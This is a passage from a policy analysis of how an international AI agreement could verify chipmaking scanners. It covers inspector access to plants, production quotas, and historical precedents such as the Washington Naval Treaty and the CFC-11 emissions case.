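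The host may also fear an attack. Inspectors know a plant's exact layout, and anyone in a clean hall could contaminate the optics or hide a transmitter. After the sabotage at Karaj in 2021, Iranian officials suggested that the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called the idea absurd, but Iran delayed the replacement cameras for months.

#### Ways to limit what inspectors see

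Arms control handles such cases with a set of practices called managed access. The host may escort inspectors, turn off screens and cover equipment, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. Baker gives an example from New START, where inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning their design. The host put the warheads under soft covers that left each one visible as a separate bump.

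A toolmaker could cover a scanner with a shroud that has openings for the tag and the serial numbers. The shroud would hide the maker's name on a lens, which would ease the fear of sanctions. But it could also hide an empty frame or the wrong kind of machine. To rule that out, the inspector could hand over a blank wafer, have the scanner expose it and then measure the lines. Their width would show what class of machine was under the shroud.

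Neutral inspectors, from countries with no scanner industry, would have less use for what they saw, and they could read tags and count crates as well as anyone. But few people outside the industry understand scanners well enough to notice a disguised one, and those who do have usually worked for a toolmaker. The United States and China would probably also insist on sending their own people, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues expects them to do at data centres. Both might accept mixed teams with a neutral majority and one expert from each side.

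#### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker argues that states have already accepted inspections that raised similar fears. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let each other's inspectors stand next to their missiles. Other states accepted cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problems of AI verification would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators solved. The argument is mainly about AI chips, but Baker notes that chipmaking machines could raise similar concerns.

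Centrifuges are a closer match for scanners than missiles are, because companies compete to sell the enriched uranium that centrifuges produce. Since the 1980s, IAEA inspectors have been able to enter the centrifuge halls of the European enrichment company Urenco at short notice, under rules that protect the centrifuge design. Baker also quotes an IAEA history that reports no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970. That is encouraging, although the IAEA was judging its own record and the history dates from 1998.

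One important difference, which Baker acknowledges, is that governments now give AI risks a lower priority than they gave nuclear war, so they will probably accept less intrusion to control those risks. Another is that the two missile powers were roughly equal, and neither needed the other's blueprints. In lithography one side is far ahead, so equal access would give China more useful knowledge than it would give the Netherlands or the United States.

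States may still refuse inspections unless they get equal access in return. According to Baker, states without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers' offer to open their own civilian plants was reportedly critical in winning them over. The United States has no scanner maker to open to inspectors, but ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in San Diego. A Chinese team at Cymer's gate would be monitoring only one part of the scanner, much as the Soviet team at Magna monitored a factory that made only one part of the missile.

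Treaties have also tended to begin with less sensitive objects. The INF Treaty brought inspectors to medium-range missiles before START extended inspections to long-range ones. An AI agreement could start with the gate and the component balance, and add visits to the assembly hall once both sides had some experience.

### Plant access in the five cases

Plant access works best in case B, where an extra tool leaves a declared plant. The toolmaker would have to get the machine past the final test and the gate, then explain the missing light source, optics and stage. Even if it smuggled the modules out one by one, it would need false production figures from three suppliers.

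Inspectors at a declared plant cannot see an undeclared one, so in case C they would have to rely on the component balance. If the secret plant took its optics from a declared supplier, the balance could show the loss. If the state had secret suppliers as well, it would not. Iraq ran part of its nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to sites the IAEA was inspecting, and this was discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. An agreement would therefore need challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand access to a site the state has not declared. Staff records might also help. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could build advanced chips. Inspectors would then have reason to ask about a group of lens engineers who all left a declared plant in the same year.

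In case D, an old foreign scanner keeps running on domestic parts. Inspectors at the light-source plant could require a registered machine's serial number for every replacement light source that leaves. A fab with an unregistered ASML scanner would then have to divert a light source meant for a registered machine, and the worn one that should have come back would be missing.

Plant access adds little in case A, where a declared tool runs more than its owner reports. Shipments of spare laser parts might reveal a large difference after a year or two, but a pulse counter on the scanner would reveal it much sooner.

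If the state ends access altogether, as in case E, the inspectors' last register still shows how many scanners it had and how many spare modules were in stock. The spare modules limit how many scanners the toolmaker could finish before its suppliers delivered more. With six light sources, two sets of optics and four stages, it could finish two scanners. A state might also restrict access gradually, through procedural objections like those at Votkinsk, and other governments would have to decide when a dispute over paperwork had become a breach.

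In every case except perhaps the first, the results depend on a complete baseline. If a state had built 40 scanners before the agreement and declared 35, even a perfect record of later production would not reveal the other five. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the earlier output from purchase records, serial numbers and interviews with staff. For Chinese immersion scanners, that task is still small, but output is due to rise in 2027, and inspectors would have more machines to trace with each year that passed without a register.

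## Limits on how many tools a state may build

Registering scanners at the factory would not limit how many a state builds, so an agreement could add a quota. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for a yearly limit on AI chips but none on tools. Iran's nuclear deal, however, restricted the manufacture of centrifuges.

A quota is a promise, so inspectors cannot learn from it how many tools a state actually builds. If a state agrees to build 20 scanners a year and builds 30, inspectors still need devices, gate checks or component counts to discover the other ten. A quota therefore cannot replace a foreign vendor as a witness, but it could make the other methods work better.

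### What a limit adds to inspection

A low limit leaves inspectors fewer machines to follow. If the limit were 20 scanners a year, they would register one every few weeks, compared with two or three a week at ASML's planned output for 2026.

A limit also makes violations easier to prove. If an agreement requires only registration, a state caught with an extra scanner can blame a clerical error and add the machine to the list. Under a limit, a state that has filled its quota must give up that scanner or another one, and inspectors do not have to show that the machine made AI chips. This benefit disappears if the quota is generous, because a state that has declared 20 scanners and may own 50 could just declare the extra one late.

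Inspectors can also compare deliveries of replacement parts with what the permitted number of machines would use. By the earlier estimates, a busy immersion scanner fires about 24 billion laser pulses a year. If its laser needs a new discharge chamber every 30 billion pulses, a fleet of 20 scanners would use about 16 chambers a year. If the supplier delivered 25, the other nine could keep about 11 undeclared scanners running. The fab might instead be stockpiling the extra chambers, so inspectors would have to look for a stockpile before accusing anyone.

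### What to count

A quota could use any of four units, and each leaves a state a different way to gain capacity.

| Unit | What it restrains | How a state could gain capacity within the limit | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools built a year | Speed of expansion | Keep every old machine running | Output of all toolmaking plants |
| Tools in use | Size of the fleet | Make each machine faster | A complete list, and proof of scrapping |
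| Total wafer capacity | Wafer passes the fleet can make in an hour | Understate a machine's speed | Measured speeds, repeated after upgrades |
| Critical components | Number of scanners the state can assemble | Improve the components or refurbish worn ones | Component plants and stocks |

A limit on yearly production is the easiest kind to check at a factory gate, but it lets the total number of tools keep growing. A state that built 20 scanners a year would have 200 domestic scanners after ten years if it scrapped none.

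A limit on the number of machines also doesn't restrict how fast they work. Twenty scanners that each expose 100 wafers an hour can make 2,000 wafer passes an hour. If engineers raise each scanner's speed to 250 wafers an hour, the total rises to 5,000. The state has kept to its limit of 20 scanners, but its capacity has grown two and a half times, as if it had built 30 more of the old machines. Such a gain is plausible for a new toolmaker whose first models are slow. ASML's immersion machines became 1.7 times faster from a much better starting point.

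A limit on total capacity would cover upgrades that make machines faster, because it would apply to the sum of all the machines' tested speeds. But a scanner that aligns its exposures more accurately can print denser chips at the same speed, so the agreement would also need a limit on alignment accuracy. Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might also cover some upgrades. It restricts research on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips", which could include work on better scanners, though the article does not mention them.

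### Tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty

Warships, like chipmaking tools, differ greatly in power, so naval negotiators had to choose a unit for limiting them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of its five signatories' capital ships, meaning battleships and similar large warships (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

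The parties also had to agree on how to weigh a ship. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog, explains that the United States objected to counting fuel because its ships had to carry more of it to cross the Pacific. The treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A speed test for scanners would cause similar arguments. A state whose machines had weak light sources would want the test to use a high dose of light, because its scanners would then score lower and it could have more of them.

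The treaty provided for no inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements made between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators had even considered a control agency. They relied on good faith and on naval attachés, officers posted to embassies. The study concludes that the signatories appear to have honoured the naval treaties, but the records of individual ships contradict this conclusion.

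In August 1936 a fuel explosion forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into dry dock at Gibraltar, where British officials examined it and found that it exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. Its standard displacement was about 11,700 tons, and Italian naval commanders had accepted the excess when they approved the design. Britain made no formal complaint. The officials could examine the ship only because it needed repairs abroad, much as a vendor's engineers can examine a scanner that needs service, but outsiders get no such opportunity when a state repairs its own machines.

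Japan's *Mogami* cruisers are a less certain case of excess weight. *Mogami Class* (1942), from the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence, gives their official displacement as 8,500 tons and estimates the real figure at 14,000. That estimate dates from after Japan had left the treaties and rebuilt the ships, so it does not show how heavy they were while the limits applied. The cruisers are a clearer example of an upgrade, because Japan built them with 6-inch guns and later replaced these with 8-inch guns. A toolmaker could do something similar by designing a scanner for 250 wafers an hour and using software to hold it at 100 until the state left the agreement.

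The United States stretched the rules too. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. According to Naval Gazing, the Americans applied this allowance to two new aircraft carriers, which they listed at 33,000 tons although each displaced 36,000. Legion Magazine's *Weasel words, workarounds and loopholes* finds that all five signatories eventually failed to respect at least the spirit of the treaty.

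Even so, the treaty stopped a race to build battleships. Naval Gazing argues in the comments below its article that the treaty did restrain the number of ships, but that a navy could exceed the weight limit by perhaps 30 percent before the cheating became obvious. A scanner's speed would be easier to hide, because a machine that works two and a half times as fast can look the same from outside. Capacity is therefore the better unit for a quota only if inspectors can test the machines and leave pulse counters on them afterwards.

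The treaty also moved competition to cruisers, which it limited in size but not in number. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes how Japan and Britain turned to building better ones. A state with a quota on scanners might similarly put its money into nanoimprint machines, which press a pattern into the coating instead of projecting it.

### Replacements, spare parts and research machines

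A limit on tools in use needs rules for replacing old ones. Under the Washington treaty, a country could replace a capital ship 20 years after it was completed. It had to tell the other parties which ship it was replacing, when work on the new one began, and the new ship's displacement and main dimensions. If scanners were also replaced after 20 years, a state with 300 of them would replace an average of 15 a year.

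The navy had to make the old ship unfit for war within six months of completing the new one and finish scrapping it within 18 months. If scanners were allowed the same six-month overlap, a state would have seven or eight extra machines at any time. An agreement could avoid this by requiring the fab to remove the old scanner's projection optics before the new scanner started work, with inspectors watching the optics being destroyed. It should also require the new scanner to have no more capacity than the old one, or make the state give up capacity elsewhere.

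A state could save unused replacement allowances for a breakout. The London naval treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a navy postpone building a replacement without losing the right to it, and keep the old ship in the meantime. A state that saved its scanner allowance for five years could build 75 machines at once. Letting unused allowances lapse after a year or two would reduce that risk, but it would also encourage the state to replace machines that still worked.

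Spare parts raise a similar problem, because a fab with enough of them can assemble another scanner. A component balance would show whether parts had gone missing, but the agreement would also have to set a limit on how many a state could keep. Scher and colleagues would prohibit the salvage of components from decommissioned AI chips without permission. The same rule for scanners would make it harder to build one machine from parts of several others, but it would hurt fabs that keep old foreign scanners running with salvaged parts. A better rule might allow salvage if inspectors record each part and the machine that receives it.

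Toolmakers also need research machines, and these can print wafers for sale. The Washington treaty let each navy keep one old capital ship as a target after removing its weapons. It also classed all aircraft carriers existing or under construction in November 1921 as "experimental", so their owners could replace them at any age. A similar exemption would suit a young scanner industry, whose first models soon become obsolete, but a toolmaker could abuse it by labelling production machines as prototypes. Inspectors could exempt a few research scanners from the quota if each had a pulse counter and a yearly limit on wafer passes.

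### The Montreal Protocol and the missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses a formula that would suit tools that cross borders. It limits each country's consumption of a chemical, defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments report these quantities every year. For scanners, the same sum would give the number of new machines that stay in a country. Subtracting scrapped machines from that number would give the change in the country's fleet.

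The formula depends on honest production figures. Reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was due to reach zero worldwide by 2010. In 2018 a study in Nature showed that emissions had been rising since about 2013. The atmospheric chemist Matthew Rigby told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, that the findings suggested a new source of around 10,000 tons a year. Old foam and equipment could hardly have released that much, so the increase pointed to new production.

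Researchers then used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace the gas. In 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* reported that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, average emissions rose from about 6,400 to 13,400 tonnes a year, and this rise accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest because the stations do not cover the whole world.

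The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found part of the explanation. After the first study appeared in 2018, it went to China and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in the foam industry, as it recounts in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before the increase.

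The case is encouraging because outsiders discovered the breach and emissions then fell quickly. But it took them about five years to notice the increase and another year to trace much of it. They also had evidence outside China's control, because the gas had drifted to stations abroad. A hidden scanner releases nothing those stations could measure. And while exposing illegal private production can lead to its closure, exposure might not close a secret plant that the government had built itself.

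### A state still building its industry

Supporters of a quota can argue that it would slow a breakout. If a state had enough memory and packaging, 60 busy scanners could make the dies for a million H100-equivalents in about six weeks. Twenty would need about four months. In both cases the chips would take several more months to finish, but the smaller fleet would give other governments more time.

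The effect would be much weaker if the quota covered only new domestic machines. China has more than 300 imported DUV scanners. If 30 of them were kept busy making AI chips, they could supply the dies for about 4.4 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with about 3 million for 20 new domestic scanners. Limiting how many scanners China builds would therefore do little to slow a breakout until the imported ones wore out or lost the service they need. To slow it sooner, the quota would have to cover every scanner in use, including imported ones.

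The main objection to a quota is that it would preserve existing inequality. If an agreement held Chinese and ASML tool output at present levels, Chinese fabs would still depend on a foreign supplier, and China is trying to end that dependence.

Japan accepted an unequal naval limit in 1922 because it expected to lose an arms race. Costlow quotes the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, as saying it would be to Japan's advantage to keep the stronger powers "tied down" to the agreed ratio. The terms were generous relative to the size of Japan's economy. According to Naval Gazing, that economy was only 18 percent as large as America's, but Japan was allowed 60 percent as much tonnage. Many Japanese naval officers still resented the ratio. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, Japan, unhappy with its second-class status, later refused to extend the naval treaties. China has less reason to accept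 such terms, since its toolmakers are growing and it may expect to catch up.

A limit that rose in steps would be easier to accept. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to meet its first limits. A scanner agreement could let a new industry grow to an agreed size, or let China replace its imported scanners one for one with domestic machines of equal capacity. The second option would end China's dependence on ASML without increasing its number of scanners, but inspectors would lose the vendor's records as China retired each foreign machine.

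Civilian demand also makes a quota hard to set. Many chips for cars and household appliances use older processes, so an agreement could exempt dry scanners and spare much of that production. But a cap that seemed generous when the parties signed could cause shortages a few years later, and fabs take years to expand. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments, which would be a long wait for the chip industry. A review every two years would be safer, with a faster procedure for shortages.

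Also, no quota could both meet civilian demand and prevent dangerous training by itself. Even under a fairly loose training limit, one busy scanner could supply the dies for a forbidden training run in about a month, and a phone industry needs many scanners. An agreement would still have to track the chips. The quota would mainly limit how many chips a state could make in a long secret effort or after withdrawing from the agreement.

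### Whether other toolmaking states would accept the same limit

An equal limit on production would be impractical. If every state could build only 20 immersion scanners a year, ASML would have to cut its planned 2026 output by about 85 percent, and fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would run short of machines. The Dutch government, which already objects to American control over ASML's sales, would almost certainly refuse. Japan, where Nikon makes immersion scanners, would probably object too.

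Giving states different production limits would repeat the quarrel over naval ratios. It would be fairer to limit the machines each state uses, calculated with the Montreal Protocol's formula of production plus imports minus exports. The Netherlands exports almost all the scanners that ASML builds, so its total would stay small even if ASML kept building them, and each exported machine would count towards the buyer's limit. The United States makes no immersion scanners, but its fabs use them and would also need a limit. China would be unlikely to accept a cap if the United States did not.

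The parties would also have to decide what happens if a toolmaking state stays outside the agreement. The Washington treaty applied its size limits to warships that members built for outsiders, but it could not limit what outsiders built in their own shipyards. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the London treaty of 1936 included a clause that protected members if a non-member built too much. A scanner agreement would probably need a similar clause, although every exception would make it easier for a member to justify expanding its own scanner fleet.

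A very low quota could also destroy the industry it was meant to restrain. Naval Gazing notes that the long pause in battleship construction severely damaged Britain's private shipbuilders. A toolmaker with too few orders might lose its optics engineers and be unable to repair the scanners already in use. The other parties might welcome that loss, which would give the toolmaker's state another reason to refuse the quota.

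### How quotas would do in the five cases

A quota could help most in case E, where the state ends access, because it would limit how many scanners the state had when it withdrew. This works only if inspectors had already verified the number and speed of the machines. The agreement would also need to limit the toolmaking plant's capacity, because a factory that built 20 scanners a year but had room and equipment for 100 could expand quickly after a withdrawal. The Washington treaty required two years' notice to leave. A similar clause would give other governments time to prepare, but a state that expelled inspectors overnight would probably ignore it.

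If the state has already filled its quota, an extra scanner leaving a declared plant, as in case B, is a clear breach that the state cannot fix by registering the machine late. Inspectors at the gate or at the component plants would still have to find the machine.

Whether a limit covers an old foreign tool kept running with domestic parts (case D) depends on what the limit counts. A limit on yearly production would not apply to it. Under a limit on tools in use, the state would have to count the old scanner and give up another if its quota was full. It might instead declare the scanner scrapped, so inspectors would need to see the destroyed optics.

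A quota on machines or rated capacity would not stop an owner from running a declared tool more than it reports (case A). A scanner that runs 60 percent of the time instead of 30 is still one scanner with the same rated hourly output. The agreement could limit wafer passes instead, but inspectors would then depend entirely on the devices that count the passes.

If the declared fleet already filled the quota, even one tool built at a secret plant (case C) would violate it. But the quota would not help anyone find the plant, and the reported figures could still add up, as they could for CFC-11.
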